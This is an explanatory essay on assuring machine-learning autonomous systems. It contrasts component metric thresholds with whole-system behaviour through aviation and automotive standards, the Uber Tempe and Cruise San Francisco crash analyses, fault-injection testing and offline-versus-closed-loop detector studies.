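# Assuring probabilistic autonomous systems: component metrics and whole-system behaviour

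## How safety approval works through parts and thresholds

Safety assurance means justifying confidence that a machine's risk is acceptable. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. Engineers in aviation, rail, the process industries and cars have long approached safety in the same general way. They decide how much risk the whole system may carry, divide that risk into requirements on the parts, and verify each part against its requirement.

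Autonomous systems built on machine learning fit this scheme badly. In machine learning, engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules, and the program makes errors at some rate even when nothing has broken. A camera-based pedestrian detector misses some of the people in front of it. Its misses tend to cluster because the fog or odd posture that caused one is still there a moment later. Most misses do no harm because the person is nowhere near the car's path, but a few could kill. A developer can therefore show that the detector reaches a required value and still have an unsafe car. The alternative, called system-level or behavioural assurance, is to gather evidence about what the complete system does in its environment. One drawback is that demonstrating a low crash rate takes a very large number of miles.

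### Dividing a risk among parts

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, lists the usual steps of a functional safety assessment. Engineers identify the hazards and their causes, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and choose safeguards. They write safety requirements for the system, its hardware and its software, and build to them. Then they verify that each component meets its specification and validate that the system is fit for its purpose. *SILs explained*, a guide from the British engineering society SOE, says that the hazard analysis has to establish which safety functions a system needs before anyone can work out, from the tolerable risk, how dependable each function must be.

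Aviation has the most explicit numerical limits. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 guidance on the systems of large aircraft, ties the allowed probability of a failure condition to its severity. A catastrophic condition, meaning multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, may occur on the order of once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) or less often. The limit for a hazardous condition, such as one that kills or seriously injures a small number of people, is 10⁻⁷. For a major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, it is 10⁻⁵. The agency began to set such limits in 1982, as designers gave aircraft more functions whose loss would be catastrophic.

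Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can go unnoticed for many flights. If the hidden failure is present no more than a thousandth of the time, the other may occur up to 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. The designer can instead accept a component that fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour if the probability of the hidden failure is at most 10⁻⁴. Each supplier then has a figure to meet and needs to know little about the rest of the aircraft, which is much of the method's practical appeal. A component metric is a measurement of one part in isolation, and a threshold is the value, fixed in advance, that the metric must reach.

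The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. One cause, such as a lightning strike, can disable several supposedly independent parts at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The FAA therefore counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and its basic rule is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. The FAA also warns in its guidance that conditions that are individually minor or major can be catastrophic in combination. Even for conventional aircraft, it treats meeting the numerical limits as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

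### Failure rates for hardware, process for software

Relays and sensors wear out at scattered times, and a manufacturer can measure their failure rates by counting failures over many units and hours. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, grades each safety function by a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* gives the range for level 4, which critical railway signalling often requires, as 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. That range applies to random hardware failures.

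Software does not wear out, but a programming mistake is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives. Engineers class this as a systematic failure. *Introduction to DO-178C*, by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. IEC 61508 therefore treats software differently from hardware. Part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010) gives a technique for calculating the probability of hardware failure, but for software it gives worked examples of applying tables of recommended methods. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2020) confirms that the standard deliberately omits such a calculation for software and calls the subject controversial. The standard instead uses "systematic capability", a non-numerical grade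 of how appropriate an item is for a function at a given SIL. IEC moved the software part of the third edition to its final approval stage in June 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027.

The corresponding standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. According to the FAA, engineers used to find design errors through exhaustive testing and direct inspection, and for simple systems they still can. In an integrated system, they may be unable to list all the states, or the number of tests may be impractical. Applicants then turn to a process approach called development assurance, a planned set of activities meant to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. How much they must do depends on the software's level, which DASA's *Section 2 Chapter 3*, from Australia's defence aviation regulator, bases on the worst credible failure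 condition the software could cause. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* counts malfunction and unintended function as failures, along with loss of function. Each level requires the developer to satisfy a set number of objectives, which Rapita Systems reports.

| Failure condition | Limit on the condition, per flight hour | DO-178C level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
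| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |

The probabilities in the table are limits on what may happen to the aircraft, and nobody measures them on the software. A team that has met all 71 objectives can show how carefully it worked, but it has no failure rate for the software.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, follows the same division. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D. At level D, the hardware target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random failures per hour. For software, the standard prescribes design rules, reviews and tests that get stricter at higher levels, but again it requires no measured failure rate.

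### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but an automatic braking system can fail to brake for a pedestrian in a dark coat even when every sensor and processor works, because the camera and its software were not good enough for that scene. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses harm from design limits, gaps in the specification, and foreseeable misuse. Engineers who apply it sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazardous scenarios through redesign and targeted tests, and search for unknown ones through varied driving and simulation.

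Such a search is limited to the operational design domain, the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which a system is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of a car that is meant to drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. The car could find its position by satellite and use a camera to judge the light and check for fog. But if a learned component interprets the camera images, it will sometimes be wrong about whether the car is inside its domain, and any safety argument that assumes the car is inside its domain will be unreliable in those cases.

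### What learned parts change

The difficulty extends beyond a single component. The National Academies and *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on automated driving, describe several places where established practice no longer works reliably.

| Established practice | With a learned part |
|---|---|
| Engineers write down what the part must do | Training data serve as the specification, and no data set covers every combination of inputs |
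| Reviewers inspect the design | A model can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, too many for a person to follow |
| Analysts prove properties of the program | Formal proofs cover narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so verification falls back on testing |
| Testers sample inputs and assume that nearby ones behave alike | A slight change of input can change the output a great deal |

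Nolte and colleagues caution that much of the difficulty of assuring automated driving comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation. This difficulty would remain even with hand-written driving software or a fully transparent network.

Probabilistic behaviour and adaptation call for different evidence, though writers on AI assurance often conflate them. A system is probabilistic if its correctness can be stated only as a rate, because its inputs, its outputs or both vary by chance. It is adaptive if its behaviour changes after approval, through updates or through learning in use. A pedestrian detector with frozen parameters is probabilistic but not adaptive. It may give the same answer every time it receives the same image, but nobody can predict which images it will receive, so an assessor needs an error rate with a margin of uncertainty. A rule-based controller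 that receives a software patch every month is adaptive, but it may not be probabilistic in any meaningful sense. Its assessor needs some reason to think that earlier evidence still applies to the current version. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) lists probabilistic behaviour and adaptation as separate challenges to traditional methods, and Nolte and colleagues set aside systems that learn during operation as an additional category.

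In an open-loop test, the system runs on recorded data, and its output has no effect on what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, whether in simulation or on a road, its actions change its later inputs. The National Academies describe a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and move closer, which may let the vision system recognise the object. A recording made from another car cannot show the benefit of slowing down, because the recorded images arrive at the same speed whatever the software decides. It also cannot show what would happen if the planner swerved into danger.

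Developers increasingly combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, follows this approach, and the National Academies describe its central requirement as evidence and reasoning behind every safety claim. A safety case can include a component metric, but developers must then explain why it is relevant to the safety of the whole system.

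### When a component threshold carries over to the system

The usual metric for a detector is recall, the share of real objects that it finds. Even for the detector alone, measured recall is uncertain. Take a hypothetical detector with a measured recall of 99.5%. Correcting for labelling and data quality lowers the estimate to 98.76%, and the lower confidence bound falls below the target. The estimated share of missed objects rises from 0.5% to 1.24%, about two and a half times as many. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use Subjective Logic, a form of probability that represents uncertainty as a separate quantity, to include such doubts about the evidence when evaluating a safety requirement. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* reports a similar exercise in which a measured recall of 98% falls to a conservative 96%, and then to about 95% once the analysts account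 for the model's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy).

If the corrected figure still clears the threshold, it supports a conclusion about the whole system provided that the test data match operating conditions, the developer knows how errors depend on one another, and the metric weights errors by the harm they cause.

An average over a test set depends on the mix of situations in that set, so it can hide poor performance in rare ones. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a standard object detector on a large collection of road images and then broke down its results by weather and time of day. Overall, it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a recall of 65.3%. Recall was 65% in clear daylight and 58% on rainy nights, but in fog at dawn or dusk the detector found only 5 of 22 people. If it had missed all 22, the overall recall would still have rounded to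 65.3%, so a threshold on the average could not have revealed the problem. With a sample of only 22, the true recall in such fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, but even 45% is well below the average.

Herd and colleagues propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation and weighting the estimates by how often each situation occurs. This leaves the average unchanged but shows about 21 times as much uncertainty around it. The method depends on knowing which situation the car was in. When the researchers deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose, and rose most where real data were scarce. A change in the mix of situations can also worsen performance when the detector has not changed. The National Academies note that learned systems tend to gain accuracy on common cases by losing it on rare ones, so a medical imaging system trained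 at a university hospital can do worse at a hospital with different patients.

Suppose a car's detector misses an object in 1% of video frames, and harm occurs only if it misses the same object in ten consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is far lower than aviation requires. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so the misses are not independent. If r is the probability that a miss in one frame repeats in the next, the probability of missing a given run of ten frames is 0.01 × r⁹, which accounts for one initial miss and nine repeats.

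| Probability that a miss repeats (r) | Probability of ten misses running |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 51,000 |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 260 |
| 1 (misses persist fully) | 1 in 100 |

The detector in every row has the same component metric, a miss rate of 1% per frame. At r = 0.9, the misses arrive in bursts that average ten frames, with long stretches without misses between them. To reduce the probability of a ten-frame miss to one in a billion with the miss rate at 1%, the developer would need r below about 0.17. Starting from r = 0.9, halving the miss rate to 0.5% reduces the probability of a ten-frame miss from about 1 in 260 to 1 in 520. Lowering r to 0.8 without changing the miss rate reduces it further, to about 1 in 750, but the developer would get no credit for this under a threshold on single frames.

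The size of r for a real detector has to be measured, and a test on unrelated still images cannot measure it. Herd and colleagues consider the usual model of independent trials with one global failure rate "rarely adequate" for learned components. Their own method lets the failure rate vary between situations, but within a situation it still treats each detection as an independent trial with a roughly constant chance of failure. This is reasonable for estimating recall in fog, but it does not give the probability of ten misses in a row.

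**Weighting by harm.** Recall counts every missed person equally. Imagine a test with 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of whom are in the car's path. One detector misses 100 people, all on distant pavements, and scores 99%. Another misses 60 people, all in the car's path, and scores 99.4%. A threshold of 99.2% would reject the safer detector and accept the other. Aviation avoids this by classifying each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard before setting a limit on its probability. The limit for catastrophic conditions is 10,000 times stricter than the limit for major ones. A detector's developer often has no comparable classification, because the harm from a miss depends on the car's speed, the distance, the planner's reaction and what the person does next.

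Burton and colleagues observe that it is often unclear how metrics for learned functions relate to safety requirements, or how to choose a suitable target value. Standards have not yet resolved this. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, assumes that the system-level safety analysis is complete before work on the AI component begins. According to Nolte and colleagues, the specification calls for traceability between the system and component levels but gives no specific method.

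## Two driverless-car crashes: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. The cars' logs let investigators reconstruct what each part of the driving software did, often to a tenth of a second. Both cars had detected the pedestrian well before hitting her, and neither car's logs showed a sensor or computer failure that could explain the crash.

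### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system that used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), starts when the radar first detected her.

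| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
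| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a "goal" that depended on its label. The usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a succession of new objects that were either standing still or travelling along the adjacent lane.

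Even if the software had correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and could predict that one would cross only from her observed speed, and only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers.

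The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held back the brakes for one second to recheck the hazard and give the operator time to take over, but it sounded no alert when that second began. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the software could brake up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, even if braking harder would have reduced the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

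The braking limits made a late prediction especially dangerous. At the permitted rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. Based on the logged speeds, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within its limits. It was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact and 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. A correct prediction at 2.5 seconds would therefore have left just enough room to stop if braking had begun at once.

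Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The Volvo system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Much of the difference in outcome came from how each system responded after identifying the danger.

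The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributor. Uber had limited its own software's emergency braking, disabled the car's factory-fitted system and stopped putting a second operator in each car. Each decision increased its reliance on the remaining operator, but Uber rarely checked whether operators were watching the road.

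### San Francisco: a pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, set off from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane, where the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The following sequence comes from a redacted engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) later filed with California's utilities regulator along with a legal review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

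| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | The software labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
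| +1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Cruise's software selected its response to a collision based partly on which side of the car had been hit. After a frontal impact with a person, it was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay still. After a side impact, it would pull over in the outermost lane. To locate the impact, the software used the tracked position of the object just before contact. The woman was lying on the road, and the lidars detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact, and selected the pull-over response.

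The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, and the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop. The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that pulling over was meant to make the car safer by taking it out of traffic.

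There is some disagreement about whether the first impact could have been avoided. Exponent concluded that it may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. To avoid contact, the car would have had to request braking by the moment she landed. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that the car had earlier accelerated from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph while she was in the crosswalk in front of it, apparently contrary to California's road rules, and that slowing down would have given it more time. The software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for what would happen to her afterwards. There is less disagreement about the dragging. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not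 have driven on without investigating.

Cruise recalled the driverless software on 950 vehicles and changed the part that detects collisions. Cruise stated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the updated car would have remained stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025 on the basis of the recall. Cruise had ceased business operations by then, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

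### Which component threshold would have caught the problem?

| | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Worked roughly as specified | Detection, action suppression, braking limits, switch-off of Volvo's brakes | Detection and tracking before the Nissan's impact, hard braking for an unidentified object, pull-over manoeuvre |
| Erred | Classification, path prediction, human operator | Tracking after the Nissan's impact, location of the Cruise car's impact, map |
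| Turned the error into harm | Each new label erased the motion history; the design left out jaywalkers and braking to soften a crash | A wrong impact location allowed the car to move; nothing required it to establish where the person was first |

A minimum recall requirement would not have caught either problem, because both systems detected the pedestrian. Uber's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Cruise's software correctly classified the pedestrian 38 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and tracked her until the Nissan struck her.

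A threshold on classification is more promising for Tempe, since the software never labelled the woman correctly, but one misclassified person could easily have little effect on an average over thousands of objects. A limit on how often a tracked object's label may change would have been more relevant. However, a developer would have had little reason to set a strict limit without knowing that the path predictor discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. Uber later changed the predictor to keep that history, which makes the same unstable labels much less dangerous.

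The San Francisco car also classified the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her. Exponent ruled this out as a contributor to the dragging, because Cruise's collision software responded to every non-vehicle object as if it were a pedestrian. In Tempe, however, unstable classification was central to the crash, so the same score for label stability would have meant something different in each car.

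The component test with the best chance of exposing the problem in Tempe would probably have been a threshold on path prediction, tested on people crossing between intersections. Uber's software would have done badly on such a test. But the company had not designed the software to account for jaywalkers, and a test set based on the same requirements might well have left them out too. Uber's fleet had also driven that route about 50,000 times without exposing the problem.

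In the San Francisco case, a developer could have set a threshold for locating impacts correctly, but the test would have had to include people lying low in front of the car. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles. If its estimate of how often such events recur is right, and they occur at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none in five million miles is between about 61% and 95%. A test set collected from ordinary driving would therefore probably not have contained the case, and someone would have had to think of it and construct it.

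A requirement on the whole car could have prevented the dragging, even with an imperfect collision detector. Koopman suggests that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. It requested remote help but started to pull over without waiting for an answer. However, a robotaxi that stops and waits can block traffic and emergency vehicles. The city had complained about this, and Koopman thinks the complaints may have influenced the pull-over design.

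### Leveson's argument that safety depends on control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has developed a general model of accidents. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) summarises it, the model treats accidents as a problem of control, and safety as a property that emerges from the whole system. Each controller, which may be software, an operator or a manager, is supposed to keep some process within safety constraints, such as "the car must not move while a person is underneath it". An accident can happen when the controllers fail to enforce a constraint, even if every component meets its specification.

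Leveson's hazard analysis method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), puts this into practice. Analysts first decide which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them. They diagram the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. Then they look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances and work out what could cause each one. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) explains that the last step is deliberately not called a fault analysis, because failures are only one kind of cause.

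In the Cruise car, "pull over" is an unsafe command if someone is under the vehicle. An analyst could start from that command, ask what might lead the software to issue it, and identify causes such as an error in locating the impact or a failure to keep tracking the pedestrian, without first estimating how often either occurs. In Tempe, the unsafe action was to withhold braking. Its causes include the path predictor and action suppression, as well as the decision to rely on one operator with little supervision.

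There is good evidence that both crashes involved ordinary component errors and that better components would have helped. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from Tempe through its September 2018 software. The new version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version contained many changes, so the replay cannot show how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from keeping the motion history. Koopman argues that slightly faster braking in the San Francisco crash would probably have reduced the initial harm, and that recognising the woman's legs in the side camera could have prevented the dragging.

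Weak management also explains much of what happened. The NTSB found inadequate risk assessment and oversight at Uber, and Koopman criticises Cruise for operating an immature system without a safety driver. Leveson's model can accommodate these findings because managers are controllers too. But a model that can accommodate almost any cause gains little support from explaining a crash afterwards. An analysis that had identified the hazard before deployment would be more persuasive. Cruise's staff initially called the San Francisco scenario an "insane hypothetical", but Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a car could throw a pedestrian into another lane. STPA depends on its analysts' judgement, and analysts who shared the staff's view could have missed the hazard.

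Better components would have reduced the risk, but component scores are not enough on their own. A developer still needs to know how the car uses a component's output before deciding which errors matter and how rare they must be.

### Testing what happens between modules

One way to test a driverless car is to corrupt the information passing between its parts and observe how the whole car behaves. Engineers have long injected faults into hardware and individual programs. More recently, researchers have injected them into the connections between modules of driving software, such as perception, which identifies objects, and planning, which decides where to drive.

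Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the output of perception before it reached the car's controls. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with one of six kinds of false perception. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delayed information and errors in angle all significantly increased the odds of a collision. A gradual linear drift in position brought the car closer to other vehicles, but the increase in collisions was not statistically significant. These results rank errors by their effect on the car, which a perception score cannot do. But they come from one traffic situation in one simulator, and the ranking could change with another planner or a pedestrian in the road.

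The same kind of error can also be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. *MoDitector* (2025) notes that driving systems can often tolerate errors in individual modules, and that it is hard to tell whether a failure began in planning or in the perception and prediction that feed it. It proposes searching for scenarios in which a chosen module causes the failure. Otherwise, a search may keep finding crashes caused by the weakest module and reveal little about the others.

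In *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shin (2026) proposes using such faults to judge whether a set of tests is good enough. In ordinary mutation testing, engineers plant small mistakes in a program and check whether the tests detect them. Shin would instead alter messages between modules for a limited time, for example by hiding an obstacle from the planner for one second. Engineers would use STPA to choose the faults. If a fault changes the car's steering or speed but causes no safety violation in any test scenario, engineers have reason to look for more demanding scenarios.

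A tester could apply this method to the Uber car by changing a crossing pedestrian's label every half second and checking whether the car still braked. This would directly test how the label changes affect braking, without needing a classifier that happened to make the same mistakes. Someone would still have to include a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in the test.

No experiments have tested Shin's proposal yet, and it is unknown whether tests that catch simple message faults also catch the more complicated failures of real cars. Fault injection can show that an error is dangerous but not how often the faults occur, so it cannot give a crash rate. Simulators can also produce different results from identical starting conditions, so testers may need many repetitions to attribute a collision to the injected fault.

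## Driving software scored on recordings and then driven

Fault injection shows what a chosen error does to one car. Developers usually also want to know whether, across many versions of the driving software, those that score higher on recorded data will drive better. Researchers can find out by scoring every version offline and then letting each one drive. They nearly always run the driving tests in a simulator, because testing dozens of versions that drive poorly on real streets would be slow and dangerous.

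In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues ran one of the first large experiments of this kind. They trained 45 neural networks to steer from camera images and left the throttle and brakes to an expert program. Offline, they measured each network's mean squared error, the average squared difference between its steering angle and the expert's. They then had the networks drive in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, with 25 trips in each evaluation.

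In a town and weather that the networks had not trained on, the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, which means that a straight-line relationship accounts for about 15% of the variation. Two of the networks had the same error in that town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In a pair with similar accuracy that the researchers examined closely, one network crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trips.

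Offline scores correlated more closely with driving performance when the tests were changed. Using the absolute error instead of the squared error raised the correlation to 0.61, and checking only whether the network chose left, right or straight raised it to 0.65. Adding images from two side cameras raised it the most, to 0.77. These images resemble what the car would see after drifting off course, so including them helps test whether the network can steer back.

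### Sixteen detectors in the same car

The most direct evidence on component metrics comes from Schreier, Renz and colleagues (*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, 2023). They trained eight designs of lidar-based object detector and saved a copy of each after 36 and 72 hours, for 16 detectors in total. They tested each one in the same simulated car, with the same tracker, learned planner (PlanT) and controller. The car drove 36 routes, each about 1.5 km long, through heavy traffic in six CARLA towns.

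**Average precision (AP)** is the standard score for a detector. It combines recall with precision, the share of reported objects that are real. A detector attaches a confidence to each report, and accepting less confident reports raises recall but usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision P against recall R:

AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

Suppose a scene contains four cars and the detector makes five reports. From most to least confident, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 for the first two cars found and 3/4 for the third. The detector misses the fourth car, which counts as 0. AP is therefore 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0), or about 0.69.

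Schreier and colleagues counted a reported box as correct only if its overlap with the real box was at least 70% of the area or volume the two covered together. This threshold allows less position error for small objects. If everything else is perfect, a box 4.5 metres long can be misplaced by about 80 cm along its length and still count as correct, but a box 60 cm long can be misplaced by only about 10 cm.

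**The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS)**, named after a large set of driving recordings, uses the distance between the centres of the boxes instead. In this experiment the limit was one metre. The score then gives half its weight to AP and half to Q, the average quality of the correct detections:

NDS = ½ AP + ½ Q

Here Q covered position, size, heading and speed. A detector with an AP of 0.7 and a Q of 0.8 would score 0.75.

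**Displacement error** takes the planner into account. The researchers gave the planner the true objects, then gave it the detector's version of the same scene, and compared the two planned paths. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between corresponding points on the paths, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the last points. If four pairs of points are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 metres apart, the ADE is 0.4 metres and the FDE is 0.9 metres.

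**The driving score (DS)** measures the closed-loop result. For each of n routes, it multiplies the percentage of the route completed (RC) by a penalty factor p for every infraction, and then it averages over the routes:

DS = (1/n) Σ (RC × p₁ × p₂ × …)

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, list penalty factors for a related CARLA benchmark: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. With these factors, a car that hits a pedestrian and finishes its route scores 50, which is higher than the 40 given to a car that stops harmlessly 40% of the way along. The driving score alone is therefore a poor measure of safety, and Schreier and colleagues also counted collisions.

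| Offline metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement error | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement error | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The table gives each correlation without its sign. AP accounts for about 82% of the variation in collisions, even though it ignores the planner. The two metrics built around the planner did worse, although researchers had proposed such metrics because they should be closer to driving. One possible reason is that a displacement in metres does not distinguish a harmless change of plan from a dangerous one, but the experiment did not test this.

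AP does not measure the runs of misses described earlier. It could still predict collisions here if the detectors that missed more objects in single frames also had more long runs of misses. It might predict collisions poorly for a detector whose errors clustered in an unusual way.

These figures are tentative for several reasons. Schreier and colleagues point out that they used only one planner, and that another might depend on different information about the objects. They also used only one simulator, which supplied the car's lane and the state of the traffic lights, so errors in perceiving those could not cause a crash. With 16 independent detectors, a correlation of 0.805 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.93. But the detectors came in pairs of the same design, so the real uncertainty is probably greater, and the small lead of NDS over AP may be due to chance. Including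 half-trained detectors probably also widened the range of quality, which makes a correlation easier to find. The metrics would be less useful to a developer choosing between two good detectors.

The offline scores also came from logs of the same drives that produced the collisions, so the test data matched the driving conditions exactly. A supplier that scores its detector on a separate data set cannot assume this match.

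### Weighting missed objects by danger

AP, like recall, counts every missed object equally. To correct for this, Schreier and colleagues gave more weight to objects close to the car. The correlation between AP and collisions rose from 0.903 to 0.955, but the correlation with driving score fell. They explain that this weighting favours defensive cars, which complete less of their routes.

Other metrics estimate the danger more fully. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a metric that predicts where each object will go and checks whether it will come closer to the car than is safe. If the detector has missed such an object, the safety score is multiplied by a factor that depends on the likely injury, from 0.9 for almost no effect to 0 for a probable death. The metric also accounts for how long detection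 takes. The paper appeared online in December 2025 but is probably a repost, since the same group's later work cites a 2020 conference paper with the same title.

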